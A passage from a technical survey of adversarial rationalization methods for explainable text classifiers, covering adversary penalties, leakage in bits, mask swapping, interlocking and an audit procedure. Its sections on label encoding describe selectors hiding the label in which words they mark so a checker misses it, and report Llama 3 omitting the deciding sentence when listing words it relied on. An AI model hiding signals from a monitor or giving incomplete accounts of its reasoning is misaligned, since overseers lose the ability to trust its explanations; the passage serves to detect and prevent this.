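**Returning to the no-information prediction.** In the first formula, a(C) is the adversary's output for the complement, an estimate between 0 and 1 of how far the comment is a personal attack. The default, a(blank), is its output when the mask hides the whole text. Carton and colleagues set this default to 0.05 by fixing the constant term in the output layer at −2.94, reasoning that a comment with no visible attack should count as harmless. If an insult left in the complement raises the output to 0.6, the penalty is 0.55², or about 0.30. If the adversary wrongly outputs 0.9 for a harmless comment, the penalty is about 0.72, whereas a penalty based on cross-entropy would have rewarded the selector for the adversary's error.

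The values that Carton and colleagues chose show how sensitive this makes the selector. They give the adversarial penalty a weight of 1 and, with the adversary in place, raise the loss for marking text to 0.0015 per word and 0.003 per transition. Marking a separate two-word insult now adds 0.009 to the loss, up from 0.0036 in the two-player model. If marking it returns the adversary's output to the default of 0.05, the selector's total loss is lower whenever leaving the insult out would have pushed that output above about 0.145, since (0.145 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.009. An insult that is obvious on its own pushes the output well above that threshold.

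Carton and colleagues train both predictors with squared error, so the quantities in their model are variances rather than bits. The best possible adversary outputs the average label for each complement, and its loss is the label variance that remains. Any other adversary's loss is higher, so the lower-bound argument still holds. They also swap masks between comments while training the adversary, so that it cannot infer the label from the pattern of blanks.

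Carton and colleagues' penalty needs a sensible default, but they note that the beer reviews have none, because the rating of a review without visible opinions is not naturally low or high. They suggest that a more general version could start from the mean and variance of the training labels and explain a prediction by the words that reduce that variance.

**Keeping a margin.** The penalty in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* compares the losses of the two predictors. It is positive while the adversary's loss is less than h above the predictor's, and zero otherwise. This caps what the selector can gain from the adversary's errors, but the adversary can still reach the margin sooner when its input is misleading than when its input is merely uninformative, and the penalty treats both cases the same.

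The cap also lets evidence through. With ideal networks, the penalty is zero when H(Y|C) ≥ H(Y|R) + h. Subtracting both sides from H(Y) gives

I(Y;C) ≤ I(Y;R) − h

so leakage can be as high as the information in the rationale minus the margin. If the rationale settles a fair binary label completely and h is 0.5, half a bit may remain in the complement at no cost. A cue that is right 89% of the time carries that much. The margin rules out leakage altogether only if h equals all the information in the rationale.

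Designers rarely know that amount in advance. In the two-cue example, the widest possible gap between the two losses is 1 − 0.258 = 0.742, so a margin of 0.742 would allow no leakage. An uninformed adversary can never satisfy a larger margin, so the penalty keeps rewarding errors beyond that point. A small margin may be too weak to change what the selector marks. With one cue in the rationale and one in the complement, the two losses are equal, so the penalty is h. At a weight of 1, the selector then marks the second cue only if h is above 0.089.

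**Maximising entropy.** Żołna and colleagues first tried raising the classifier's loss on images with the marked pixels removed, but this produced masks with adversarial artefacts, which change a network's prediction without hiding the object. They then maximised the entropy of the classifier's output instead. Their images come from ImageNet, which has many similar categories, so a mask can raise the classification loss by changing the prediction from one breed of dog to another while leaving the dog recognisable. To make the output uncertain across all the categories, the mask has to cover whatever makes the animal recognisable.

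The entropy penalty also responds to overconfidence, which can make the leakage measured by cross-entropy look small. The adversary that put 99.9% on its cue had a measured leakage of only 0.002 bits. But its output has an entropy of 0.011 bits, close to zero and far below the 1 bit of an uninformed guess, so the penalty would still push the selector to mark the cue.

The entropy penalty is lowest when the adversary answers 50%, which is a problem when labels are unequally frequent. If one comment in ten is an attack, an adversary with no evidence should answer 10%. A selector facing a slow adversary could lower the penalty by leaving in words that weakly suggest an attack, moving the adversary's answer towards 50%. A penalty that returns the adversary to the actual label frequency would avoid this. The first and third penalties have the practical advantage that they can be calculated without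 the true label, although the adversary needs labels for its own training.

Żołna and colleagues apply their size penalty only when the classifier's prediction for the whole image differs from its prediction for the image without the marked pixels. The mask can grow without penalty until removing those pixels changes the prediction, and then training starts to shrink it. They set the penalty's weight so that the masks cover about half of each image on average.

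### What the margin loss guarantees

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* supports its loss with a theorem. With a limit of s selected words and t transitions, the selector minimises

L_p + λ₁ max{L_p − L_c + h, 0} + λ₂ × (words beyond s) + λ₃ × (transitions beyond t)

The paper prints both cross-entropies with a minus sign, which reverses their meaning, and reuses L_c for the penalty on transitions. In the formula above, L_p and L_c are ordinary positive cross-entropies, and L_c always refers to the adversary's loss.

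The theorem is that a selection is a global minimum of this loss if it is sufficient, satisfies the margin, and stays within both limits. The proof goes term by term. No rationale can carry more information about the label than the whole text, so L_p is at least H(Y|X), and it equals H(Y|X) exactly when the rationale is sufficient. The other terms are never negative. The margin penalty is zero exactly when the margin holds, and the last two terms are zero exactly when the selection is within the limits. A selection that meets all three conditions minimises every term, and therefore their sum. If such a selection exists and the weights are positive, every global minimum meets all three conditions.

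The proof assumes that the predictor and the adversary are powerful enough, and well enough trained, for their losses to equal H(Y|R) and H(Y|C). It also assumes that some selection meets all the conditions, but often none does. With a limit of one cue, no selection in the two-cue example is sufficient. In real text, exact sufficiency requires the predicted probabilities to be the same with the rationale as with the whole text. The rationale would have to include even a word that shifts them by a thousandth, and a short rationale has no room for every such word. When the conditions conflict, the minimum is a compromise that depends on the weights, and the theorem does not guarantee how complete the selection will be. Even when all the conditions can be met, the margin allows the leakage described above.

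The researchers also trained with a different loss from the one in the theorem. They replaced both cross-entropies with accuracies to keep the selector's rewards within a fixed range. In the two-cue example, this means the predictor's accuracy gives the selector no reward for marking the second cue, because it is 90% with either one cue or both. With both, it is 98.8% on the 82% of texts where the cues agree and 50% on the rest, which averages to 90%. The adversary's accuracy falls from 90% to 50% when the selector marks the second cue, so the whole incentive to mark it comes from the penalty.

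### Training the selector on the complement alone

If the penalty on the complement does so much of the work, the selector might not need the predictor's loss at all. Liu and colleagues drop it in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* One classifier learns to predict the label both from whole texts and from complements. The selector is rewarded for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, so it should remove whatever changes the answer most, subject to a target length and a penalty on transitions. With an ideal classifier, the average divergence is

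H(Y|C) − H(Y|X) = I(Y;X) − I(Y;C)

The data fix the first term on the right, so maximising the divergence is the same as minimising leakage.

The aim is to stop selectors from marking features that merely accompany the cause of the label. Liu and colleagues use the example of beer reviews labelled for appearance. Beers from good brands tend to look and taste good, so comments on taste help to predict the label even though annotators based it on the comments on appearance. In an ordinary two-player game, a selector that has found nothing yet can improve by marking either kind of comment. In this method, the selector gains nothing by removing only the taste comments, because the appearance comments left in the complement already contain everything that taste could add. The selector is rewarded only when it removes the comments on appearance.

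That protection ends once the selector has marked the appearance comments. In a numerical example from Liu and colleagues, a taste comment matches the appearance label 75.6% of the time. With the appearance comments gone, the taste comments are the best remaining evidence and reveal about 0.2 bits about the label. The selector can raise its reward by marking them too, and only the target length discourages this.

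Dropping the predictor's loss can also make it harder for the selector to start marking cues. With a penalty of 0.3 per cue and leakage as the only other term, the loss in the two-cue example is 0.742 for no cues, 0.831 for one and 0.600 for both. Marking both is still best, but if the selector starts with neither and adds one at a time, its loss rises before it falls. When the predictor's loss is included, each added cue lowers the total loss. The target length that Liu and colleagues use avoids this form of the problem, because the selector must mark some words anyway, and replacing an irrelevant word with the first cue still reduces leakage by 0.211 bits.

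### Comparing the rationale with the full input

An adversary can also help without reading the complement. In *Learning from the Best*, Sha, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2021) wanted to give the selector more detailed feedback than whether the prediction was right. Their example is a legal case in which a man stole a phone from a dormitory. The selector leaves out the words that describe the theft, and the predictor gives theft a probability of 0.64 instead of 0.99. The lower probability indicates a problem with the rationale as a whole, but not what is missing.

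Their method, adversarial information calibration, adds a second model, the guider, which reads the full text and predicts the label without having to explain itself. Before it predicts, the guider condenses the text into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The predictor does the same with the rationale, and both models pass their vectors through the same output layer. The adversary, here called a discriminator, receives one of these vectors and estimates the probability D that it came from the full text. The selector and predictor together minimise

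−log D(vector from the rationale)

which is low when the discriminator mistakes their vector for the guider's. The discriminator trains in the opposite direction, in alternation with the rest. Its printed loss is −log D(vector from the full text) + log D(vector from the rationale). The second term has no lower limit, unlike the −log(1 − D) that adversarial networks usually have in its place.

If the guider's vector recorded every detail of the text, the predictor could match it only by reading the whole text. Sha and colleagues therefore add a penalty that limits how much information the vector holds about the input, so that it keeps little beyond what the label requires. A second penalty limits the selection itself. Instead of penalising transitions between selected and unselected words, they use a pretrained language model to favour fluent phrases, which links "he" more closely to "stole"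 than to the full stop before it. When they removed the guider and discriminator, recall fell on all three aspects of the beer reviews. *Rationalizing Predictions by Adversarial Information Calibration* (2023), an extended version, adds a test on recognising hate speech.

The comparison finds missing evidence only if that evidence changes the feature vector. In the two-cue example, a model that reads both cues gives its top label a probability of either 98.8% or 50%, while a model that reads one always gives it 90%. A discriminator can tell these apart, so the loss pushes the selector to add the second cue. With the image made of two identical halves, a predictor that reads the left half can compute anything that a network could compute from the whole, so the discriminator finds no difference. A comment with five insults is closer to the second case. The limit on the guider's vector makes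 the problem worse because it removes repetition that isn't needed to predict the label. If a moderator needs to see all five insults, the adversary has to read the complement, which is the text the selector left out.

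## Keeping the training stable and free of hidden signals

A complement contains the words the selector did not choose and gaps where the rationale was, and a network can learn to use those gaps as a signal. In moderation, the selector marks text mostly in comments that contain an attack, so an adversary can do well by predicting "attack" whenever there is a gap.

The penalty then stops working, because the adversary can use either an insult left in the complement or the gap created by marking it. Marking the insult no longer makes the adversary's task harder, so it doesn't reduce the selector's penalty.

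### Swapping masks

Carton and colleagues break the link between gaps and labels by showing the adversary some comments with the wrong mask. They sort the comments in each training batch by label, then pair the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Each comment has a 50% chance of receiving its partner's mask instead of its own. The table adapts their invented example and shows each blank as a square.

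| Comment | Label | Its own complement | Swapped? | What the adversary reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moron, please leave me alone, jerk | Attack | □, please leave me alone, □ | No | □, please leave me alone, □ |
| you are a real piece of work | Attack | you are a □ □ □ □ | Yes | you are a real piece of work |
| this article is a good piece of work | Harmless | this article is a good piece of work | No | this article is a good piece of work |
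| don't jerk me around, thanks | Harmless | don't jerk me around, thanks | Yes | □'t jerk me around, □ |

After the swaps, one attack and one harmless comment have gaps, and one of each has none. Gaps therefore don't predict the label, and the adversary can reduce its loss only by using the words. Every comment keeps its correct label, but the swaps may slow the adversary's learning because some of its training texts are unlike the complements it will be tested on. The selector's penalty always uses the real complement.

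The pairing removes the signal completely only when the labels are balanced. Suppose 10 comments in a batch of 100 are attacks, and the selector marks something in each attack and nothing elsewhere. On average, five attacks keep their gaps and five harmless comments receive gaps. The 80 harmless comments in the middle of the ranking swap masks only with one another, so they have no gaps. Half of the comments with gaps are then attacks, compared with 10% of the whole batch. The gaps still carry 0.09 bits about the label, down from 0.47 without the pairing. Filling each batch with equal numbers of attacks and harmless comments would remove the remaining signal, but the adversary would then learn from batches in which attacks are far more common than on the site.

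### When the selector sends the label in code

The predictor can also read the mask, which in this case benefits the selector. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives a simple example with two labels. The selector works out the label from the full text, then marks only the first word if the label is 0 and only the last word if it is 1. The predictor can then get the label from the marked word's position. This rationale is as compact as possible and formally sufficient, but it doesn't explain why the text has that label. The paper calls this failure degeneration, and later work calls it label encoding.

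An adversary penalises this code because nearly all the evidence remains in the complement. If the text determines a balanced binary label, leakage stays close to its maximum of 1 bit. The selector can reduce the penalty only by moving the evidence into the rationale.

Codes in real models are harder to recognise. When the same researchers trained a two-player model on short passages about the appearance of beers, it tended to select colours, such as "dark-brown/black color" in a positive review and "yellow" in a negative one. Most of these passages begin with the colour, so a selector can use some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. Colour may also be real evidence about appearance, but the model was right on only 76.4% of held-out reviews, against 82.3% for a classifier that read the full text. This gap suggests that the model had learned a code that did not generalise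 to new reviews. The researchers think such codes are less likely when the model predicts a rating on a scale, because the selector then gets more detailed feedback.

Giving the selector a predicted label makes the problem of hidden signals worse. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* does this to improve accuracy. A separate classifier predicts the label from the whole text, and the selector receives this prediction along with the text, so it is less likely to mark evidence for the wrong answer. But the prediction also makes the label easier to encode. An ordinary selector has to learn to classify texts from noisy feedback before it can send a reliable code, while a selector given the label only has to learn a signal, such as marking a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. In the experiments, this version degenerated badly without an adversary, and adding one largely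 restored the quality of the rationales.

However, the adversary doesn't prevent every code. Suppose the selector can mark ten words and the insults in a comment take up six. It can mark all the insults, leaving no evidence for the adversary to use, and then put a spare mark on a comma in attacks and on a full stop in harmless comments. The comma would give an ideal predictor no extra information, because the insults already identify the attack. But a real predictor may learn to use punctuation more easily than insults. A moderator would then see every insult marked, even though the prediction depended on the comma instead.

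The penalty for marking text is a weak defence against hidden signals. At the weights Carton and colleagues use with an adversary, marking an isolated extra word adds 0.0075 to the selector's loss, so marking one as a code lowers that loss whenever it reduces the predictor's squared error by more than 0.0075. Their mask swapping does not prevent this, because they apply it only to the adversary. The predictor trains on the selector's real masks and can learn any code in them.

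### A code that leaves nothing in the complement

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a general definition of encoding. Let v be a set of positions in the input, X_v the content at those positions, and E_v a variable that equals 1 when the selector chooses exactly v. A selection encodes the label Y if, for some rationales that occur with positive probability, Y still depends on E_v once X_v is known. This means the selector's choice of these positions helps to predict the label beyond what their content reveals. The paper's example is a system that shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour when it is not. The choice to show height helps to predict pneumonia, even though the height itself does not.

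The definition also covers codes that an adversary cannot detect. In an example from Puli and colleagues, the input is three fair coin flips, A, B and C. The label matches A 90% of the time when C is 1, and matches B 90% of the time when C is 0. Suppose the selector marks A when C is 1 and B when C is 0, and never marks C. The complement then contains C and the coin that doesn't affect the label, and given these two the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Leakage is therefore zero, even though the rationale omits C. The predictor can still work out C from which coin is marked.

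The table compares this selection with two others, in bits. "Content alone" means that the predictor knows the values of the marked coins but infers nothing from which coins the selector chose.

| The selector marks | Leakage | Loss of a predictor trained with the selector | Loss from content alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, whichever counts | 0 | 0.469 | 0.637 |
| That coin and C | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
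| Only C | 0.266 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A reader who uses content alone and sees A but not C can assign only 70% probability to the label matching A, because half the time A is unrelated to the label. The label actually matches A 90% of the time, so the loss is 0.637.

Leaving out the switch worsens neither prediction nor leakage for the selector, and it avoids the penalty for one mark. The three-player loss therefore favours the code whenever that penalty is above zero, however good the adversary is. Puli and colleagues describe two published tests, ROAR and FRESH, as scoring a rationale by how badly a model predicts the label from everything else. They prove that both tests also favour the coded selection, giving it their best possible score.

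Such switches probably occur in real data. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of patients with chest pain. If a patient's level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, images of the heart will be most useful for predicting whether the patient survives. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explanation that shows only the chosen image leaves out the blood test that made it relevant.

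Puli and colleagues found the same omission in a language model. They wrote short reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film, followed by a sentence that either ended the review or swapped the two adjectives. They asked Llama 3 to predict the sentiment towards the film and to select every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that described the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

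### Detecting codes and training against them

Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training can favour codes even when good evidence is available. If the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as possible labels, a selector and predictor that are penalised for each marked feature will mark at most one at the optimum. They illustrate this with an earlier system, L2X, which classified 96% of images of handwritten digits correctly when allowed to mark a single pixel. Each image has 784 pixels, far more than the ten positions needed to signal ten digits.

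Their test for codes, EVAL-X, uses a separate classifier trained on random masks. Each mask keeps each feature with 50% probability, regardless of the input, so its pattern carries no information about the label and the classifier can learn only from the visible content. The researchers then give this classifier the selector's rationales. Its accuracy on the single pixels that L2X selected was 11.4%, about the same as guessing. Retraining a classifier on the rationales would not reveal the problem, because the new classifier would also learn the code.

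The same idea works during training. In Jethani and colleagues' method, REAL-X, the predictor trains only on random masks, and the selector learns to choose features that help this predictor do well. The selector gains nothing from an arbitrary code, such as a comma for attacks, because the predictor never had a chance to learn it. On the digits, the evaluator was right 86.7% of the time with REAL-X's selections. A three-player game could combine a predictor trained this way, which discourages codes, with an adversary that discourages leaving out evidence.

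The selector also gets some reward for marking a switch. In the three-coin example, adding C to the rationale reduces the loss from 0.637 to 0.469 bits, a gain of 0.168, whereas with a jointly trained predictor it gains nothing. But if the penalty for each mark is above 0.168, the selector still leaves C out. Puli and colleagues observed this when they limited REAL-X to one feature, and it reproduced the coded selection on at least 80% of their simulated inputs. In a second task, a coloured patch determined which of two animal photographs set the label. REAL-X, limited to one patch, always marked the photograph that set the label and left out the colour.

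They describe EVAL-X as a weak detector of encoding, since the selection with its best possible score never encodes, but under a length limit that score may be out of reach. In the three-coin example, EVAL-X prefers the coded selection, with a loss of 0.637, to the selection of C alone, which has a loss of 1 but hides nothing. A strong detector would rank every selection without a code above every selection with one. Their own test, STRIPE-X, achieves this by subtracting a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

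STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × average of I(E_v; Y | X_v)

The mutual information is zero if and only if the selection contains no code. In the three-coin example it is 0.147 bits, so the coded selection scores −0.637 − 0.147α. This falls below −1, the score for marking only C, once α exceeds about 2.5. Puli and colleagues set α to 20. A selection without a code cannot score below −H(Y), so any score below that indicates a code.

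These guarantees assume accurate estimates. STRIPE-X needs an additional classifier to predict what the selector will mark, and a large α magnifies that classifier's errors. The model trained on random masks gets little training on short rationales when texts are long. Masks that keep each word with a probability of 50% leave about 50 words of a 100-word comment and almost never as few as ten. Varying the share of words kept from one mask to the next would give the model more short rationales to train on.

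### Getting a gradient through the mask

Lei and colleagues' way of training the selector from sampled masks is called a policy gradient. Carton and colleagues and *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* use it too. It relies on the identity

gradient of the average loss = average of [loss × gradient of log p(mask | text)]

where both averages are over masks drawn from the selector's probabilities. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose a selector has to decide about a single word, marks it with a probability of 50%, and has a loss of 0.9 if it marks the word and 1.0 if it doesn't. With respect to the word's score before the sigmoid, the true gradient is −0.025. A single sample gives either 0.45 or −0.50, depending on whether the selector marked the word.

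Subtracting a baseline from the loss reduces the noise without changing the average. With a baseline of 0.95, both outcomes in this example give exactly −0.025. A baseline helps less in a 100-word comment, because the same loss is used to assign credit to all 100 decisions. Drawing several masks per text would also help, though Carton and colleagues found that one per training pass was enough.

Other methods reduce noise but introduce some error. The straight-through method uses the 0-or-1 mask to compute the loss, then calculates the gradient as if the mask had contained the selector's probabilities. The Gumbel-softmax method adds random noise to the selector's scores and replaces the hard choice with a smooth approximation. REAL-X combines the approaches by using a smooth version of the mask to build a baseline for the policy gradient.

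A selector can also avoid sampling by giving each part of the input a value between 0 and 1, as Żołna and colleagues do with pixels and *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* does with words. Gradients then flow normally, but a value of 0.5 leaves half of the evidence in the rationale and half in the complement. Carton and colleagues expect an adversary to push such values towards 1, because it can use any evidence left in the complement. Żołna and colleagues found that masks trained against a changing classifier had values closer to 0 or 1 than masks trained against a fixed one. Even so, a network can amplify a faint signal, and users see each word as either highlighted or not. Designers should therefore round the mask to zeros and ones before judging what it leaves out.

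### How the selector and predictor lock each other in place

Even with perfect gradients, the two networks can get stuck. The predictor learns only from what the selector marks, so it handles familiar evidence well and unfamiliar evidence badly. Training then pushes the selector to keep marking the familiar kind. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this interlocking and illustrates it with a two-sentence text from which the selector can pick only one sentence. The first sentence is more informative than the second. The table shows the loss that both networks share.

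| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

Suppose training starts badly and reaches the bottom right-hand corner. If the selector alone switches to the better sentence, the loss rises from 2 to 10. If the predictor alone switches, it rises to 20. The loss falls to 1 only if both switch together.

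Gradual change doesn't solve the problem. If the selector picks sentence 1 with probability p, the predictor fitted to sentence 1 has an average loss of 20 − 19p, and the one fitted to sentence 2 has an average loss of 2 + 8p. The better of the two gives a loss of 2 at p = 0, which rises to 7.3 at p = 2/3 before falling to 1 at p = 1. The paper proves that this kind of rise between the ends is general. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in the selection probabilities. The loss of the best predictor at each point is the lowest of these lines, which forms a curve that can only bend downwards. Its low points are therefore at the ends, and training can settle at the wrong one.

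An adversary may help because it trains on the text the selector leaves out. If the selector keeps picking sentence 2, the adversary learns to use sentence 1, and the penalty pushes the selector to pick sentence 1 instead. The penalty can also flatten the hill in the selector's loss, though not necessarily by enough. The best adversary's loss bends downwards for the same reason as the best predictor's, but the selector is trained to raise it, so the penalty bends upwards. In the paper's comparison on ordinary beer reviews, the three-player model matched human annotations no better overall than the two-player one.

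The paper's remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that reads the whole text but gives some sentences more weight than others. The same weights determine which sentences go into the rationale. Every sentence with some weight affects the second predictor, so it can learn from text that the rationale leaves out. The selector trains on the second predictor's loss, and a further term keeps the two predictors' outputs close.

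To test A2R, the researchers deliberately caused interlocking. They first trained the predictor for up to 20 passes on only the opening sentence of each beer review, which usually describes the beer's appearance, and then trained the full system to explain aroma ratings. The opening sentence contained the annotated evidence for aroma in only 0.5% of test reviews, but after 20 passes of this pretraining, the two-player model picked it in 80.5% of reviews and A2R in 41.5%. For palate ratings, the two-player model picked it in 100% and A2R in 97.0%, so neither model recovered. A version of A2R without the term linking the predictors also failed. The researchers suspect that the long pretraining had made the predictor so confident that its gradients almost vanished. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) objects that A2R cannot guarantee an escape from interlocking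 and requires tuning an extra weight.

Training the predictor on random masks, as REAL-X does, should also prevent interlocking, because the predictor learns from every part of the text, regardless of which parts the selector picks.

### Training in stages

Another approach is to train the predictor on full texts before the selector can narrow what it sees. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* did this for AskUbuntu, a collection of questions about the Ubuntu operating system. The task was to decide whether two questions were related. The researchers trained in three steps:

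1. Train a classifier on the full text.
2. Freeze it, use it as both predictor and adversary, and train the selector against it.
3. Unfreeze everything and train all the networks together.

They report that this was much more stable than training everything together from the start, and their explanation applies to any selector that samples its masks. During training, a word with a selection probability of 20% appears in one mask in five, but at test time the selector marks only words above 50%. Early in training, almost every word is below that threshold, so the rationale at test time is empty even though the predictor receives about 20 words from each 100-word text during training. The validation score therefore doesn't change, and designers can't tell when the predictor has begun to overfit. Marking a fixed number of the highest-scoring words during validation would avoid the problem.

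With this schedule, the best validation score often came only a few passes into step 3, so the researchers may have stopped training before the selector had finished learning. They suggest this as one reason their AskUbuntu complements still contained a lot of useful text. A selector that stops near the end of step 2 has trained mainly against a frozen adversary, so it has the weaknesses of that kind of training.

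Żołna and colleagues also start with a pretrained classifier and update it slowly. They found training more stable when the selector learned only from images that the classifier had labelled correctly before masking. If the classifier is wrong about the whole image, its output on the masked image shows little about what the mask removed.

### Keeping earlier adversaries

An adversary can forget. While learning to see through the selector's latest trick, it may lose the ability to detect an older one, and the selector can then return to that. The pool of past classifiers that Żołna and colleagues keep reduces this risk. In outline, their algorithm is:

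1. Put the pretrained classifier in the pool.
2. Use the current selector to mask a batch of images, and take one gradient step with the newest classifier on both the masked and the original images.
3. Add the updated classifier to the pool.
4. Draw one classifier from the pool, choosing the newest half the time.
5. Take one gradient step with the selector, using the classifier drawn in step 4 as the adversary.
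6. Thin the pool, then return to step 2.

Without thinning, the pool would grow with every step, so the researchers keep one classifier from every 100 or 1,000 steps and remove one at random whenever the pool reaches 30.

The researchers compared several pools of classifiers by how often a box drawn around the mask failed to match the object's true position. The error was 53.5% with only the original classifier, which never changed, 36.5% with only the newest, and 41.3% with both. The larger pools reached 36.1% and 36.2%. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from retraining the adversary. The larger pools reduced the error by at most another 0.4 points, though ten repeated runs with the best pool all fell between 36.0% and 36.3%. When the researchers trained the selector to raise the classifier's loss instead of its entropy, the pool gave no improvement over the newest classifier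 alone. It makes sense to start with a single retrained adversary and add a pool if its performance keeps rising and falling.

### Setting the default output, the length budget and the penalty weight

With ordinary random starting weights, a network's output for a blank text is about 0.5. This is a problem when most texts have nothing to mark. For a harmless comment with a label of 0, an empty rationale would give a squared error of 0.25, and the selector can reduce this only by marking harmless words that the predictor can learn to associate with a low label. Training therefore encourages the selector to highlight text where there is nothing to find, and perhaps to use the highlighted text as a code.

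Carton and colleagues chose a default of 0.05, which reduces this error to 0.0025. At their two-player weights, marking one isolated word adds 0.003 to the loss, so marking anything in such a comment can no longer lower it. The predictor could in principle learn a suitable default by itself, but fixing the default at 0.05, or just starting it there, gave a lower loss, even after long training, and rationales closer to the annotators'.

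Their networks have no constant terms before the output layer, so the constant in that layer alone determines the default output for a fully masked text. If a network has constants elsewhere, designers need to check this output, and can train the network on fully masked texts labelled with the default. When there is no natural default, the frequency of the label is a reasonable choice. For example, if 10% of texts are positive, the constant in the output layer should be ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2.

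The length budget should be large enough to hold the evidence but leave little room for a hidden code. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* set the budget for one set of beer reviews by having people estimate how much of the text was relevant in a small sample. An average is less useful when the amount of evidence varies widely, as it does in online comments. A target of 15% is too small for a comment made up of insults, and it forces the selector to mark something in a harmless one. A penalty per selected word lets the length vary, but if the penalty is too high, it can overwhelm the noisy gradient from the predictor. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* reports that selectors then tend to mark either every word or none.

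The length penalty, applied to each marked word, and the weight of the adversarial penalty should be tuned together. Carton and colleagues fix the weight at 1 and vary only the length penalty, trying seven values from 0.0003 to 0.0021 per word. They reason that marking more text almost never makes the prediction worse, so the adversarial penalty and the predictor's loss both favour marking evidence, and only the length penalty opposes them. The strength of the adversarial penalty therefore matters only relative to the length penalty. They chose the length penalty by comparing rationales with a few hundred comments that people had marked. Without such annotations, designers can fix the average rationale length and raise the adversarial weight until a newly trained adversary stops getting worse at predicting from the unmarked text.

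### Diagnosing a failed run

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary predicts well even when the rationale contains all the evidence | It reads the gaps in the complement | Swap masks between high and low labels, in balanced batches |
| The predictor is accurate, but the rationale consists of punctuation or other trivial words | Label encoding | Test the rationale with a model trained on random masks, and train the predictor the same way |
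| The adversary finds nothing, but the rationale predicts poorly when judged on content alone | A code, or a missing word that decides which other evidence counts | Estimate how much the choice of words reveals about the label, and lower the price of marking |
| The selector keeps marking the same kind of sentence from early in training | Interlocking | Pretrain the predictor on full texts, or add a predictor that reads the whole text |
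| The selector marks everything or nothing | The price of marking is too low or too high for the strength of the gradient | Adjust the price, and use a baseline or several masks per text |
| Rationales contain words in training but are empty at test time | Every selection probability is below 50% | Mark a fixed number of the highest-scoring words during validation |
| The selector marks words in texts that contain no evidence | The default output is wrong, or the length target is fixed | Set the default to suit a text with no evidence, and use a price per word |
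| The adversary's performance keeps rising and falling | The selector exploits the newest adversary's mistakes | Update the adversary more often, or keep a pool of earlier versions |
| A mask with intermediate values hides the evidence, but the rounded mask does not | Faint mask values cover words that rounding returns to the complement | Push the values towards 0 and 1 during training, and judge only the rounded mask |

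## Checking a trained selector for missing evidence

At the end of a successful training run, the adversary predicts little better than chance. This is weak evidence that the rationale is complete, because the selector was trained to make that particular adversary fail. The selector may have moved the evidence into the rationale, or it may have left some out in a form that the adversary misreads.

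Suppose a selector marks a cue where the cue is right and leaves it in the complement where the cue is wrong. The two labels are equally likely, and the cue matches the label in 90% of texts. The training adversary predicts whichever label the cue indicates. It is right half the time in the 90% of texts where the cue has been removed and always wrong in the other 10%, so its accuracy is 45%. A new adversary trained on the same complements learns to predict the opposite label when it sees the cue, and is right 55% of the time. The complements contain 0.1 bits of information about the label, which anyone who reads 45% as "no better than chance" will miss.

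The judge should therefore be a network that the selector has never trained against. Published comparisons do not always meet this standard. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes training an independent predictor on the text left out by its two-player models, but not for its three-player models, whose scores seem to come from the adversary used in training. If so, the comparison favours the three-player models.

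### The audit in order

1. Freeze the selector, round its masks to zeros and ones, and save the complement of every text.
2. Train new adversaries on these complements. Use several architectures, several random starts for each, and as much tuning as a classifier of full texts would get.
3. Choose the best adversary on validation texts, then measure its accuracy and cross-entropy on test texts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on blank texts, on whole texts, and on texts that have lost a random selection of the same length.
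5. Train one more adversary on the masks alone, without any words.
6. Convert the results into bits.
7. Read the complements that the best adversary classified correctly with the most confidence, since these are the likeliest to contain missed evidence.

If there are enough labelled texts, the check should use only texts that the selector has not seen. A selector that has memorised its training texts may leave less evidence unselected in them than in new texts.

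Different architectures detect different kinds of evidence. A model that only counts words will learn to detect a stray insult even from few training texts, while a large pretrained language model can also detect sarcasm or a reply that implies an insult. Żołna and colleagues checked their image masks with 21 networks of the type used in training and 16 of other types. None of these had trained on masked images, so the check shows whether a mask defeats many existing classifiers, but not whether a classifier could learn to use what remains after masking. Step 2 therefore involves training.

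### From accuracy to bits

If a binary label is balanced and a fresh adversary has error rate e on test complements, then

leakage ≥ 1 − h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

Here h(e) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The label starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Once the adversary's guess is known, the only uncertainty left is whether the guess is wrong, which is at most h(e) bits. The guess therefore provides at least 1 − h(e) bits of information about the label, and the complement must contain at least as much because the guess is based on it.

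An adversary that is right 80% of the time has an error rate e of 0.2. Since h(0.2) = 0.722, at least 0.278 bits have leaked. The last column of the table gives the most that could have leaked if no adversary could do better. This is 1 − 2e, because h(p) is at least 2p for any p up to 0.5.

| Adversary's accuracy | Leakage is at least (bits) | Leakage is at most, if this is the best possible accuracy |
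|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.007 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.714 | 0.90 |

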